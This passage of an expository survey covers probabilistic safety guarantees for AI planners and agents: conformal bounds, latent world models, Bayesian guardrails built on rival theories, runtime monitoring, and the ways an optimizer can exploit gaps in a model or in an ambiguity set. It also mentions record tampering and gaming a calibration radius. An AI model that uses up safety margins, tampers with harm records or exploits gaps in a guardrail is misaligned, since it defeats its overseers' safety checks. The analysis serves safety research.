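In theory, each problem's gap is the largest over all control sequences that look acceptable in the model, so the bound would hold for whichever sequence an optimizer chose, as in the coverage argument. In practice, Natraj and colleagues tried ten sequences per problem, all from the same type of planner. A stronger optimizer might find a sequence with a much larger gap. The guarantee also holds only on average over problems, like the conformal coverage in Guo's tests.

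Ma and colleagues bound the error separately at each time step and use a verification program to check that no state within the bounds is unsafe. They also train the policy to pass this check. They compared their method with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning in seven simulated settings. When balancing a pole on a cart, none of the existing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs gave a high certified probability of safety for at least 50. Two of the existing methods had long guarantees for drones, but only because the drones had learned to stay almost still. In a running task, two others earned more reward but with weaker safety.

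The certified safety probabilities are low. With the paper's settings, the safety theorem cannot certify more than 83%, even if all 2,000 test runs pass the check, because it combines a 10% allowance for prediction error, a 5% allowance for sampling and a correction for the number of test runs. The theorem also assumes that the error bound holds for each starting state separately, whereas ordinary conformal calibration guarantees it only on average over starting states. If the planner divides the 10% allowance equally among the steps, 1,000 calibration trajectories give finite error bounds only for plans of at most 100 steps.

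### Planning from camera images

For many robots, we have only camera images and no list of the relevant physical quantities. A latent world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns how that list changes with each action. The planner then works entirely with latent states.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal error bounds to this setting. The method surrounds each predicted latent state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true one, and divides the permitted failure probability equally among the steps. The planner then computes how these errors spread, allowing for its own feedback, to obtain a tube of latent states that the system might reach. The planner must keep this tube away from states that a separately trained classifier marks as unsafe.

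Simulation tests of the method used 35 combinations of start and goal for each task. In one task, two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The robust planner avoided the obstacle every time and reached the goal in 89% of runs. Versions of the planner without the tubes reached the goal slightly more often but were safe in 69% to 78% of runs. An existing latent safety filter was safe in 37%. When a robot had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above a set height, the robust planner complied in 94% of runs, compared with 25% to 31% without the tubes. On a simpler arm-control task, the tubes made no difference to safety.

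The harm rate could still be as high as 8% after 35 runs without an accident. The theoretical guarantee assumes that prediction errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, but the planner may choose unusual states where this assumption could fail. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the tube within a region that contains most of the calibration data.

LUCID, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), uses a Kullback–Leibler ball around the model's predicted distribution for the next latent state as its ambiguity set. Conformal calibration sets the ball's radius. At each step, an adversary picks the distribution in the ball that is worst for safety, while the robot learns the best response. A second condition penalizes the adversary for choosing latent states that look unlike the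 training data.

In one version, the predictions are normal distributions, and the adversary can change only their mean and spread. This excludes the distributions with a small, remote spike that made Kullback–Leibler margins so large in the vessel example, but it may also exclude a rare fault. The adversary lowers an expected safety score, so a good score does not guarantee that the probability of harm is below a particular limit, such as 1%.

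The first test used a simulated car with known disturbances, so the correct answer could be computed. When the steering reversed at random, the car crashed in 11.4% of runs with a filter based on the model's average predictions, and in 3.8% with LUCID. With random pushes to the car's position, the rates were 21.8% and 2.1%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second would slide onto a third. The sliding block's weight and friction varied, and the robot could not observe them. The table shows how often two task policies succeeded and failed under each filter. The remaining runs ended in neither success nor failure.

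| Filter | First policy: success / failure | Second policy: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| Worst of several samples | 46% / 50% | 46% / 48% |
| LUCID without the training-data condition | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

Sampling had little effect here, probably because a few random draws rarely include the bad outcomes. Without the training-data condition, the adversary could generate implausible accidents for almost any action, and the robot never completed the task.

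Reducing failures did not always lead to more successes. The researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. LUCID cut the failure rate from 47% to 11%, but the success rate only rose from 33% to 34% because most of the avoided failures became unfinished tasks.

LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% when used as a safety filter on a physical robot serving a fried egg from a spatula. When the robot instead used LUCID to choose among proposed actions, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%, with 20 trials per method. These are large improvements, but the remaining failure rates are far too high for a dangerous system's safety case.

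### When the representation omits the hazard

A ball in latent space protects against physical errors only if latent distance reflects physical danger. Seo and Bajcsy tested this with the simulated car by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with straight-line distance between latent states, calibrated in a similar way. The resulting filter marked 79% of safe states as unsafe with the reversing steering, and 25% of unsafe states as safe with the random pushes. In both cases, conformal calibration determined the size of the set but could not correct its shape.

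The problem is worse if the latent state omits the hazard. Suppose the vessel's wall can corrode, which lowers the bursting pressure from 10 to 8, and the latent state records the pressure but not the condition of the wall. A sound vessel and a corroded one at a pressure of 9 then have the same latent state. The distance between them is zero, so a ball of any radius includes both or neither, and a classifier that reads the latent state must classify them the same way. If corrosion doesn't affect how the pressure changes, the model's predictions will also be accurate. Calibration on prediction error will then produce a small radius, even though the model omits the corrosion that determines whether the vessel bursts at this pressure.

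Some omissions do show up in the model's predictions. In a version of the block task with fixed weight and friction, the remaining uncertainty came from details the images did not show clearly and from the model's own approximations. Compared with a filter that used average predictions, LUCID still reduced failures from 39% to 18% with one task policy and from 35% to 25% with the other. The missing details made the outcome less predictable, so the model had learned a wider spread of outcomes for the adversary to use. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the adversary cannot recover an outcome the model never learned to represent.

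A designer can look for omissions in the latent state by calibrating against physical outcomes as well as latent ones. Nath and colleagues do this by showing their classifier images of known violations and raising the threshold for "safe" until only a small fraction of those images would pass. If the latent state didn't capture the violations, the threshold would have to rise so far that many safe states would fail too, and the designer would notice. But this works only for hazards that someone thought to include in the labeled images, and a corroded wall may look the same as a sound one on camera.

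## Can a set of rival theories replace a ball around one model?

No ball around a model will include a corroded wall if the model cannot represent corrosion. An engineer who suspects corrosion can write a second model that includes it and require the harm bound to hold under both. The ambiguity set is then a list of rival theories about how the vessel works, and the coverage argument applies if the true theory is on the list.

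Philosophers and statisticians have long used sets of distributions to express belief. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits Isaac Levi with the term credal set for a closed, convex set of this kind, and Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets. "Convex" means that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member. A finite list of theories isn't convex, but adding all the mixtures doesn't change a chance constraint. A mixture's probability of harm is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The verifier therefore only has to check the listed theories.

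A set of rival theories is useful when nobody can defend a particular probability for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest listing possible human behaviours. They doubt that a model of people could be both highly accurate and interpretable, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. A list stays readable, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Ten pedestrians with four possible behaviours each give about a million.

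### Averaging and the worst case

Suppose the engineer has three theories about the vessel and has assigned each a posterior probability (its probability given the data so far). In one theory, the vessel is corroded and bursts at 8 instead of 10.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm at a setting of 6.87 | Highest setting with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: standard deviation 1 | 80% | 0.09% | 7.67 |
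| Storm: standard deviation 1.5 | 15% | 1.8% | 6.51 |
| Corroded: standard deviation 1 | 5% | 12.9% | 5.67 |

At 6.87, the posterior-weighted average of the three harm probabilities is 1.0%. A controller that limits this average therefore permits the setting, while one that limits the maximum runs the vessel at 5.67 or below.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions works like a vote, and it goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest prediction on the committee is always at least as high as the correct member's.

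If the engineer runs a large fleet in which the three conditions occur in these proportions, the average rule keeps the fleet's burst rate at 1%. But a corroded vessel in that fleet bursts 12.9% of the time, and the rule relies on the 5% being right.

More pressure readings can't distinguish the corroded theory from the calm one, because both predict the same pressures. If the readings support the calm theory, the storm theory's posterior falls towards zero, but the corroded theory stays one-sixteenth as probable as the calm one, and its posterior ends up at 5.9%. With the storm ruled out, the average rule permits a slightly higher setting of 6.97, at which a corroded vessel bursts 15% of the time.

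### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. They start with a prior probability for each theory and update it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under that theory and rescaling so that the results sum to 1.

Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The list of theories may be infinite but must be countable, its members must all predict different distributions, and the true theory must be on it with a positive prior. The posterior of the true theory then converges to 1. To get a bound, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest value of

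posterior × probability of harm

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. After some finite number of observations, the estimate is never below the true probability. By then the true theory has the highest posterior. If the guardrail picks another theory, its product must be at least as high as the true theory's, and since its posterior is lower, its probability of harm must be higher.

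The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. With each observation, the log of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories' predictions. In the vessel example, the storm theory, if true, would overtake the calm one after about eight readings. The corroded theory, even if true, would never overtake the calm one because both make the same predictions, which violates the condition that all theories differ.

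### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that also lets several theories make the same predictions. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than β times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − β,

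P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) among the theories kept,

at every time step and for every action the agent might consider. The number of theories kept is always finite.

The proof follows the quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by

(the average probability that all the theories gave to z, weighted by their posteriors) / (the probability that the true theory gave to z).

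The observation comes from the true theory, so the expected value of this factor is the true probability times the ratio, summed over every z that could occur. The true probability cancels, leaving the sum of the averaged probabilities, which is at most 1. W therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever reaches 1/β times its starting value is at most β. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If holding the share never makes money on average, the chance that its price ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty.

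With probability at least 1 − β, the posterior of the true theory never falls below β times its prior. If the corroded theory is true, and its prior and β are both 5%, then with probability at least 95% its posterior never falls below 0.25%, and a guardrail with α just below 0.25% never drops the theory.

As in the coverage argument, searching through many plans can't invalidate the bound. The guarantee that the true theory stays on the list also holds at all times simultaneously, so replanning doesn't require a larger β. The risk of harm still accumulates across actions, as it did with the safety filter in the previous section.

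A simpler bound in the paper doesn't need the list. It divides the highest product of posterior and harm probability by β times the true theory's prior. At a setting of 6, the corroded theory gives a harm probability of 2.3%, but the simpler bound gives 46%. At 6.87 the bound is about 260%, so it's useless there.

### Experiments

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten 0s and 1s, and the machine has a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each payout is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. The agent has 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list, all with equal priors. An episode lasts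 at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment used 10,000 episodes for each of several limits on the harm probability. A guardrail given the true theory allowed almost no deaths at strict limits but many at a limit of 10%. One that averaged over the posterior allowed no deaths at strict limits and many at looser ones, and it generally earned less reward than the guardrail given the true theory. With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the dependent-data bound rejected almost everything. With α close to 1, it rejected little, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the independent-data bound was about as cautious as the dependent-data one with a low α, although its assumptions don't hold here.

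The theorem gives no guarantee for the intermediate values of α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.1%, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.005%. At an α of 10%, the guardrail starts with only ten of the 1,024 theories, chosen by the tie-breaking rule. At 0.005%, it starts with all of them, including the theory that the hidden list is all 1s. With a 10% limit on harm, it would then reject every arm before the first action in about 57% of episodes.

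The researchers also measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low, so the good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms.

The setup also favors averaging, because the hidden list is drawn from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested agents whose prior was badly wrong. Their agents choose between two arms, one of which pays more often. In "risky" worlds, that arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. Ordinary Bayesian agents average over safe and risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds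 and averages only over which arm pays more often. Regret is measured against the best policy for each world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

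Averaging did exactly as well as the worst-case rule when most worlds were risky and the prior was accurate, but it was disastrous when the prior was wrong. When most worlds were safe, the worst-case rule prevented the few catastrophes, but its median regret was about a hundred times higher. These are toy problems with a handful of theories, and the worst-case agent's list always included the correct kind of world.

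### If the true theory is missing

All the bounds above assume that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. The LessWrong post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To confirm the assumption, a designer would have to show that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The post adds that when the assumption fails, the guarantee disappears rather than gradually weakening.

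The assumption is hardest to defend when the world contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a known list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not itself be on the list, so if one player uses it, the other player's list doesn't contain the strategy they are trying to learn. More generally, a learner can't hold a complete theory of a world that contains agents as complex as itself.

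The objection goes slightly too far, because the bound can hold without coverage, for example if some theory on the list overstates the danger. But updating can remove that protection. Suppose a valve leaks on half of all days, and the list has only two theories, with equal priors. Under one the valve leaks on 90% of days, and under the other on 10%. Using the worse theory's estimate would be safe. But once dry days outnumber leaky ones by two, the posterior of the 90% theory is about 1.2%. With β at 5%, α can be just under 2.5%, so the guardrail drops that theory and estimates the risk at 10% when it is really 50%. The probability that this happens within the first 100 days is about 84%.

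Bengio and colleagues generalize this example and show that the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. The true distribution is an equal mixture of the two theories, so it belongs to the credal set they generate. A designer who never removes theories would keep the protection this set provides, but would have to stay cautious about every theory permanently.

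*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research programme, defines safety relative to the posterior instead of the true world. Its guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm, an average over theories. The paper states that its theorems don't settle whether the data and the prior are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

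### Broader priors

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's blog post about the 2024 paper, describes the assumption as a "sufficiently broad prior". A longer list is more likely to contain the truth, and it requires little extra data. If K theories start out equally likely, the guardrail can drop a false one once the data are about K/β times as likely under the true theory as under the false one. If the storm theory is true and β is 5%, ruling out the calm theory takes about 19 readings with three theories on the list and about 77 with a million.

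The larger drawback is overcaution. A broad list will include theories that fit all the data but wrongly predict that harmless actions are harmful, and no amount of data of the same kind will rule them out. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions to the agent.

Keeping extra theories on the list is sometimes useful. Suppose that under one theory a signal means harm has occurred, and under another it means only that harm has been recorded. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so both stay on the list if α is small enough. If tampering with the record counts as harm under these theories, the guardrail can forbid the first attempt without any earlier example of it.

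### A ball around each theory

The theories don't have to be exactly right if each one has some room around it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set Q of models with a scientific motivation and assume that none of them is correct. They rate each decision by

min over all distributions P of { expected payoff under P + λ · (the least Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to a model in Q) }.

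Distributions outside Q also count, but the penalty reduces their influence as they get further from the nearest model in Q. The paper calls these outside distributions a "protective belt". If λ is infinite, only the models in Q matter, and a lower λ represents more fear that they are wrong. This rule applies to expected payoff. For a chance constraint, the corresponding set is a union of balls, one around each model in Q.

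For the vessel, putting a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.01 around each theory tightens the 1% limit to 0.16% and lowers the highest permitted setting from 5.67 to 5.05. If the corroded wall fails at 7.5 instead of 8, the harm rate is 3.4% at the old setting and 0.7% at the new one.

Kosoy and Pathak study theories that are incomplete from the start. Each theory gives a credal set of possible outcomes for every action, and the learner tries to do as well as the best policy that the true theory could guarantee. The truth then only has to be consistent with one of the theories, not match it exactly. But their results concern reward and don't bound the probability of harm.

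### Monitoring for surprise

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking at run time for signs that the world model is wrong. Simply switching off the system may be dangerous, for example if it controls a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup that can reach a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

Monitoring works best for errors that show up before they do damage. Suppose the vessel runs at 5.67 and the standard deviation rises to 2, higher than in any of the three theories. A monitor designed to detect exactly this change would take about 30 readings to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the storm theory. At 1.5% per reading, the vessel has a 37% chance of bursting in that time. The valve that sticks and adds 12 units would produce a reading that is very unlikely under every theory, but the vessel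 would burst on that same reading. A monitor that measures only pressure would never detect the corrosion.

### How the two kinds of set compare

A list of theories works best against structural errors that someone can describe. To include corrosion in a ball around the calm theory, the engineer can count the lost wall strength as two extra units of fluctuation. The ball must then be large enough to contain a shift of two units, so it also contains many distributions that nobody believes in. For sets that contain all three theories, the table gives the margins below 10 required at a 1% limit.

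| Ambiguity set | Margin |
|---|---|
| The three theories | 4.33 |
| The three theories, each with a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.01 | 4.95 |
| One Kullback–Leibler ball around the calm theory, radius 2 | 20.1 |
| One order-2 Wasserstein ball, radius 2 | 22.7 |
| One order-1 Wasserstein ball, radius 2 | 203 |

Only the first two leave a usable vessel. But the three theories alone give no guarantee against small perturbations, such as a standard deviation slightly above 1.5. A ball covers every change within its radius, including ones that nobody thought of. If a system's designer knows the main hazards but not their exact parameters, a small ball around each theory seems better.

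A short list is also easy to compute with. If each theory has a normal distribution and safety is a linear condition, each theory adds one convex constraint, without the yes-or-no variables that made Wasserstein balls hard. With realistic theories, the main difficulty is finding the posterior. Exact Bayesian updating is usually intractable, and Bengio and colleagues expect that neural networks will have to approximate it. Bengio notes that such approximations can converge to the true posterior with more computing power, without more data. Finding all the theories above the cut-off is harder still, because the dangerous theory may be improbable. If its posterior probability is 0.25%, a random sample of 100 theories from the posterior has a 78% chance of missing it.

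Incomplete theories can also make the computation harder. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learning algorithm for a case with linear rewards and constraints, where the possible actions and outcomes form balls. They proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard.

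## Where can an optimizer still exploit the model?

An ambiguity set limits which plans an optimizer may choose, but the optimizer still picks the permitted plan with the highest payoff. That plan can use up the safety margin, depend on something the set gets wrong, or change the conditions the set was meant to describe.

### Using up the permitted risk

When a riskier plan scores higher on the objective, the optimizer raises the worst-case probability of harm until it reaches ε. The true probability may be much lower, depending on how closely the true distribution resembles the worst-case one.

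With the order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.50, the vessel runs at 2.34. Under the worst-case distribution, 1% of the fluctuations are far out in the tail and the vessel bursts 1% of the time. The true distribution has no such cluster in the tail, and under it the vessel bursts about once in six million readings. If the set instead contains only normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 1.5, the worst-case distribution is the true one, and the harm rate is exactly 1%. The actual harm rate can also reach the worst-case rate when someone chooses the conditions after seeing the plan, as an attacker does when probing a security system.

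Search also narrows the gap between the true risk and the bound. In the earlier example of eleven vessels whose sets all contained the true distribution, the vessel the optimizer chose burst 1% of the time, while one picked at random and run at its permitted limit would burst only 0.25% of the time. The bound still holds, but a designer who measures the spare margin on randomly chosen plans will overestimate the margin for the plan the optimizer chooses.

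The constraint also limits only how often harm occurs. An optimizer can accept much worse accidents within the permitted 1% if that raises the payoff, unless the designer limits their severity too, for example with CVaR.

### Errors outside the set

Suppose the vessel has a second pump. Running it at a level y between 0 and 2 adds y to the payoff and y × η to the pressure, where η is an independent normal fluctuation. The set describes ξ correctly, with standard deviations up to 1.5, but fixes the standard deviation of η at 0.2 when the true value is 1.

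The second pump then looks almost free of risk. The optimizer runs it at the maximum and sets x to 6.39, and the vessel bursts 7.4% of the time. With the second pump off, the rate would be 1%. If the set had the right value for η, the best level for the pump would be only about 0.7. The mistake about η would do no harm to a controller that never used the second pump, but it leads this optimizer to run the pump at its maximum. Widening the set for ξ would lower x without correcting the mistake.

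Restricting the optimizer to a short list of plans does not always prevent exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that for some finite lists of policies, every model reverses the true order of at least one pair unless it ranks the whole list correctly or gives every policy the same value. By contrast, under mild conditions, any finite list has an imperfect reward function that avoids such reversals. A short list still helps with a chance constraint, because the designer may be able to test each plan's risk directly.

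### Tuning the radius

Whoever sets the radius can also shrink it until a favored plan passes. With an order-1 ball around the vessel's nominal distribution, a setting of 6.5 passes if the radius is at most 0.0084, and a setting of 7 passes if it is at most 0.0037. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the harm rate is 1.0% at 6.5 and 2.3% at 7. The data cannot determine which radius is right, because even with 1,000 readings from the nominal distribution, the sample mean alone can be off by about 0.06 at 95% confidence, far more than either radius.

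If a designer would have shrunk the radius as far as some minimum to pass the plan, the coverage guarantee is only as good as the guarantee at that minimum. The designer can also adjust other choices, such as the order of the ball. For the vessel's earlier sets, changing from an order-1 ball to an order-2 ball raised the highest permitted setting from below zero to 2.34, although both balls were just large enough to contain the true distribution. A designer can justify the change, but should do so before knowing which plan it permits.

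One safeguard is to fix the radius before the search, based on how much risk of disappointment is acceptable. Van Parys and colleagues use a radius r equal to the required decay rate of that risk. They show that for small r, the amount added to the predicted cost is proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the cost in the data, so halving that amount means accepting a quarter of the decay rate. This trade-off accounts only for sampling error.

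### When the plan changes the distribution

The analysis so far assumes that the optimizer's choice of plan doesn't change the true distribution. But a car that starts keeping a wider safety margin around pedestrians may change how they walk. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. The margin's calibration would then be invalid, because it relied on data collected at the old distance.

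Let Pₓ be the true distribution when plan x is in use. A decision-dependent ambiguity set 𝒫(x) gives each plan its own set, and the constraint becomes

sup { P(harm under x) : P ∈ 𝒫(x) } ≤ ε.

To guarantee the bound whatever the optimizer chooses, 𝒫(x) must contain Pₓ for every plan x that the constraint permits. Data collected under one plan can directly support this condition only for that plan.

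*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) gives an early general framework that includes decision-dependent moment, divergence and Wasserstein sets. *Decision-dependent Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Fonseca and Junca, 2023) lets both the center and radius of a Wasserstein ball depend on the decision.

The related field of performative prediction studies models that change the outcomes they predict, as a credit-scoring model does when applicants alter their finances to get a better score. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) describes this response with a distribution map, which gives the distribution that each decision produces. The paper's ambiguity set contains every map that stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler radius of the nominal map at every decision. If the true map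 is in the set, the worst-case expected loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every decision, which is the coverage argument applied to maps.

### A vessel that responds to its setting

Suppose that running the vessel harder makes its pressure less steady, so that the true standard deviation is 1 + 0.1x. The engineer collected all the data at x = 0, where the standard deviation is 1. The nominal distribution is then exactly right at x = 0, and more readings there would only confirm it.

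The table gives the highest setting that each rule permits at a 1% limit. In the last three rows, the ball is centered on the nominal distribution and its radius grows with x, so the ball is always just large enough to contain the true distribution.

| Rule | Highest permitted setting | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | 7.67 | 9.4% |
| Fixed order-1 ball, radius 0.01 | 6.34 | 1.25% |
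| True response known | 6.23 | 1% |
| Growing Kullback–Leibler ball | 4.06 | 0.001% |
| Growing order-2 ball | 3.67 | 0.0002% |
| Growing order-1 ball | 0.82 | practically zero |

At the nominal choice of 7.67, the standard deviation is 1.77, so the margin of 2.33 covers only 1.32 standard deviations.

The fixed ball comes close to the limit by luck. The order-1 distance between the nominal and true distributions is about 0.08x, so a ball of radius 0.01 contains the true distribution only for settings up to 0.13. It still permits settings up to 6.34 because an order-1 ball adds θ/ε = 1 to the margin, which happens to be nearly enough. If the standard deviation rose by 0.2 per unit instead of 0.1, the ball would permit the same maximum setting, and the harm rate there would be 5.3%.

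The growing order-1 ball has a valid guarantee, but it gives up 87% of the payoff that would be safe. At a setting of x its radius is 0.08x, which adds about 8x to the margin, so the highest permitted setting solves

10 − x = 8x + 2.67.

As before, most of this margin guards against a remote spike of probability, which the higher-order ball partly excludes.

A fixed set can also be valid. A fixed order-1 ball of radius 0.065 also permits settings up to 0.82, and it contains the true distribution at all of them. A decision-dependent set has an advantage when some plans disturb the system more than others. A designer can then use a small radius for plans close to those already tested and a large one for unfamiliar plans, which makes the optimizer less likely to choose the unfamiliar ones.

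Knowing something about the response helps more than choosing a better ball. Suppose the engineer models the standard deviation as 1 + 0.1x and is sure the true slope is between 0.05 and 0.15. Centering an order-1 ball on this model, as Fonseca and Junca's framework allows, raises the permitted setting only from 0.82 to 1.40. If the engineer can also assume a normal distribution, the permitted setting is 5.69.

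### Estimating the response

A designer can learn the response in a given direction only by trying plans that vary in that direction. Xue and Sun give an example where a decision shifts the data by an unknown matrix times the decision. A designer who tries a few decisions learns the matrix's effect only on combinations of the changes tried. An optimizer may still move in some other direction, as it did when it used the second pump.

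One test used credit data with nine features. The model correctly described how people would change two of them but assumed that they would not change the other seven. The ordinary method did better than the robust one when that assumption was true, but the robust method did better in the worst case when the other features responded moderately or strongly. In a separate test, the model was wrong about how strongly applicants would respond, and the robust method's potential benefit also grew with the size of the possible error. Both tests measured average loss, so they do not show how well the robust method limits rare harm.

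Xue and Sun also propose a way to choose the radius. The designer lists possible response maps, finds the best plan for each candidate radius, and keeps the smallest radius whose ball contains the true distribution for that plan under every map on the list. This tunes the radius for coverage rather than to let a favored plan pass. The chosen radius protects only against the responses on the list.

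### Do decision-dependent sets help in practice?

*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* compares decision-dependent ambiguity sets with fixed ones on two business problems. In one, a seller chooses prices and stock levels for two or three products, and raising one product's price shifts demand to the others. In the other, a planner chooses where to open facilities, which affects customer demand. The sets limit the mean and second moment of demand, and in the decision-dependent version these moments depend on the chosen prices or locations.

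For the pricing problem, the study used 25 training sets of 100 demand scenarios each and tested the resulting decisions on 30 sets of 500. Decision-dependent sets reduced out-of-sample cost by up to 11% and disappointment, measured as the amount by which actual cost exceeded predicted cost, by up to 65%. For facility location, the average cost reduction was up to 7%. Disappointment remained positive on average with both kinds of set, so modeling the response reduced the optimizer's curse but did not eliminate it.

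The comparison favors the decision-dependent sets. In the pricing test, demand followed the response formula those sets assumed, so the experiment measures the benefit of knowing the formula and doesn't test what happens when it is wrong. The facility problems included an extra "attractiveness" factor to make the effect of decision dependence more visible. The pricing charts plot the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each gain, so typical gains may be smaller.

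Most of the gain in the pricing problem came from tracking changes in mean demand. The results changed little when the variance responded more strongly to prices. The vessel differs because its mean stays the same and all the danger comes from the changing spread. The study covers expected cost and leaves chance constraints to future work.

Problems with decision-dependent sets also take longer to solve. With three products and 5,000 scenarios, the pricing problem took about 25 minutes in one configuration, while the fixed-set versions took less than a minute on average. The next table gives average times for facility location with 500 scenarios, using the study's own decomposition method for both kinds of set.

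| Candidate sites | Fixed set | Decision-dependent set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 s | 259 s |
| 15 | 221 s | 1,339 s |
| 20 | 765 s | 7,540 s |

In the study, the facility problem took 2 to 12 times longer to solve with decision dependence than with a fixed set when the same method was used for both. But a general-purpose solver handled the largest fixed-set problem in 69 seconds, about a hundred times faster than the best time for the decision-dependent version.

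### Recalibrating after each change

The controller can deploy a plan, collect new data, and plan again, instead of modeling the response. If we ignore sampling error, the controller in the vessel example runs at 7.67, then 5.89, 6.30, and 6.21, and settles at 6.23. It finds the right setting without knowing the response formula, but its first deployment has a harm rate of 9.4%.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies this process for chance constraints. The goal is a self-consistent plan, which is the best of the plans that are safe under the distribution that this plan itself creates. In each round, the method samples outcomes under the current plan and finds the best plan that is safe for every sample. Zhu and Han prove that the process converges to a unique solution if a change in the current plan causes a smaller change in the next one, and if the number of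 samples grows at a suitable rate. They demonstrate the method on a filter for malicious prompts to a language model, where the filter and the attackers' prompts reach a stable equilibrium.

The vessel's controller converges only if the standard deviation rises by less than 0.43 per unit of setting. If it rises by 0.5, the controller measures small fluctuations at 0 and moves to 7.67, then measures such large fluctuations there that it returns to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Each time it runs at 7.67, the harm rate is 32%.

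Even when the process converges, each round's guarantee applies to the old distribution. Zhu and Han's sampling theorem, for example, bounds the new plan's risk under the conditions the old plan created. Binny and Dixit's method has the same limitation. It recalibrates a car's or robot's safety distance from the latest interactions, and in simulations with two or three agents it raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Its convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the distribution, measured by order-1 Wasserstein distance, can produce only a small change in the calibrated distance. Binny and Dixit suggest that the ratio of the second change to the first is at most 1 under mild assumptions. The theorem's assumption cannot hold for every possible change. For the vessel, a change of 0.01 in order-1 distance can raise the 1% threshold from 2.33 to 3.66, an increase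 about 130 times as large as the change that caused it. The assumption may still hold for the changes that actually occur.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) adds robustness to repeated retraining. It centers a Wasserstein ball on the latest data and lets the ball's size depend on the deployed model. Its algorithms converge to a stable point, where the deployed model is already optimal for the data it generates. A stable point need not be the best choice, because another model might create more favorable conditions. Finding that model is hard because its data usually become available only after deployment. Under a chance constraint, settling for a stable plan can lower the payoff, but the plan still keeps the probability of harm within the limit under the distribution it produces.

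Wang and colleagues assume that losses are smooth, which rules out treating harm as a yes-or-no event. They also assume that the distribution changes gradually with the model. An earlier method imposed a similar condition on the worst-case distributions, and *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls that condition unrealistic.

### Keeping every step safe

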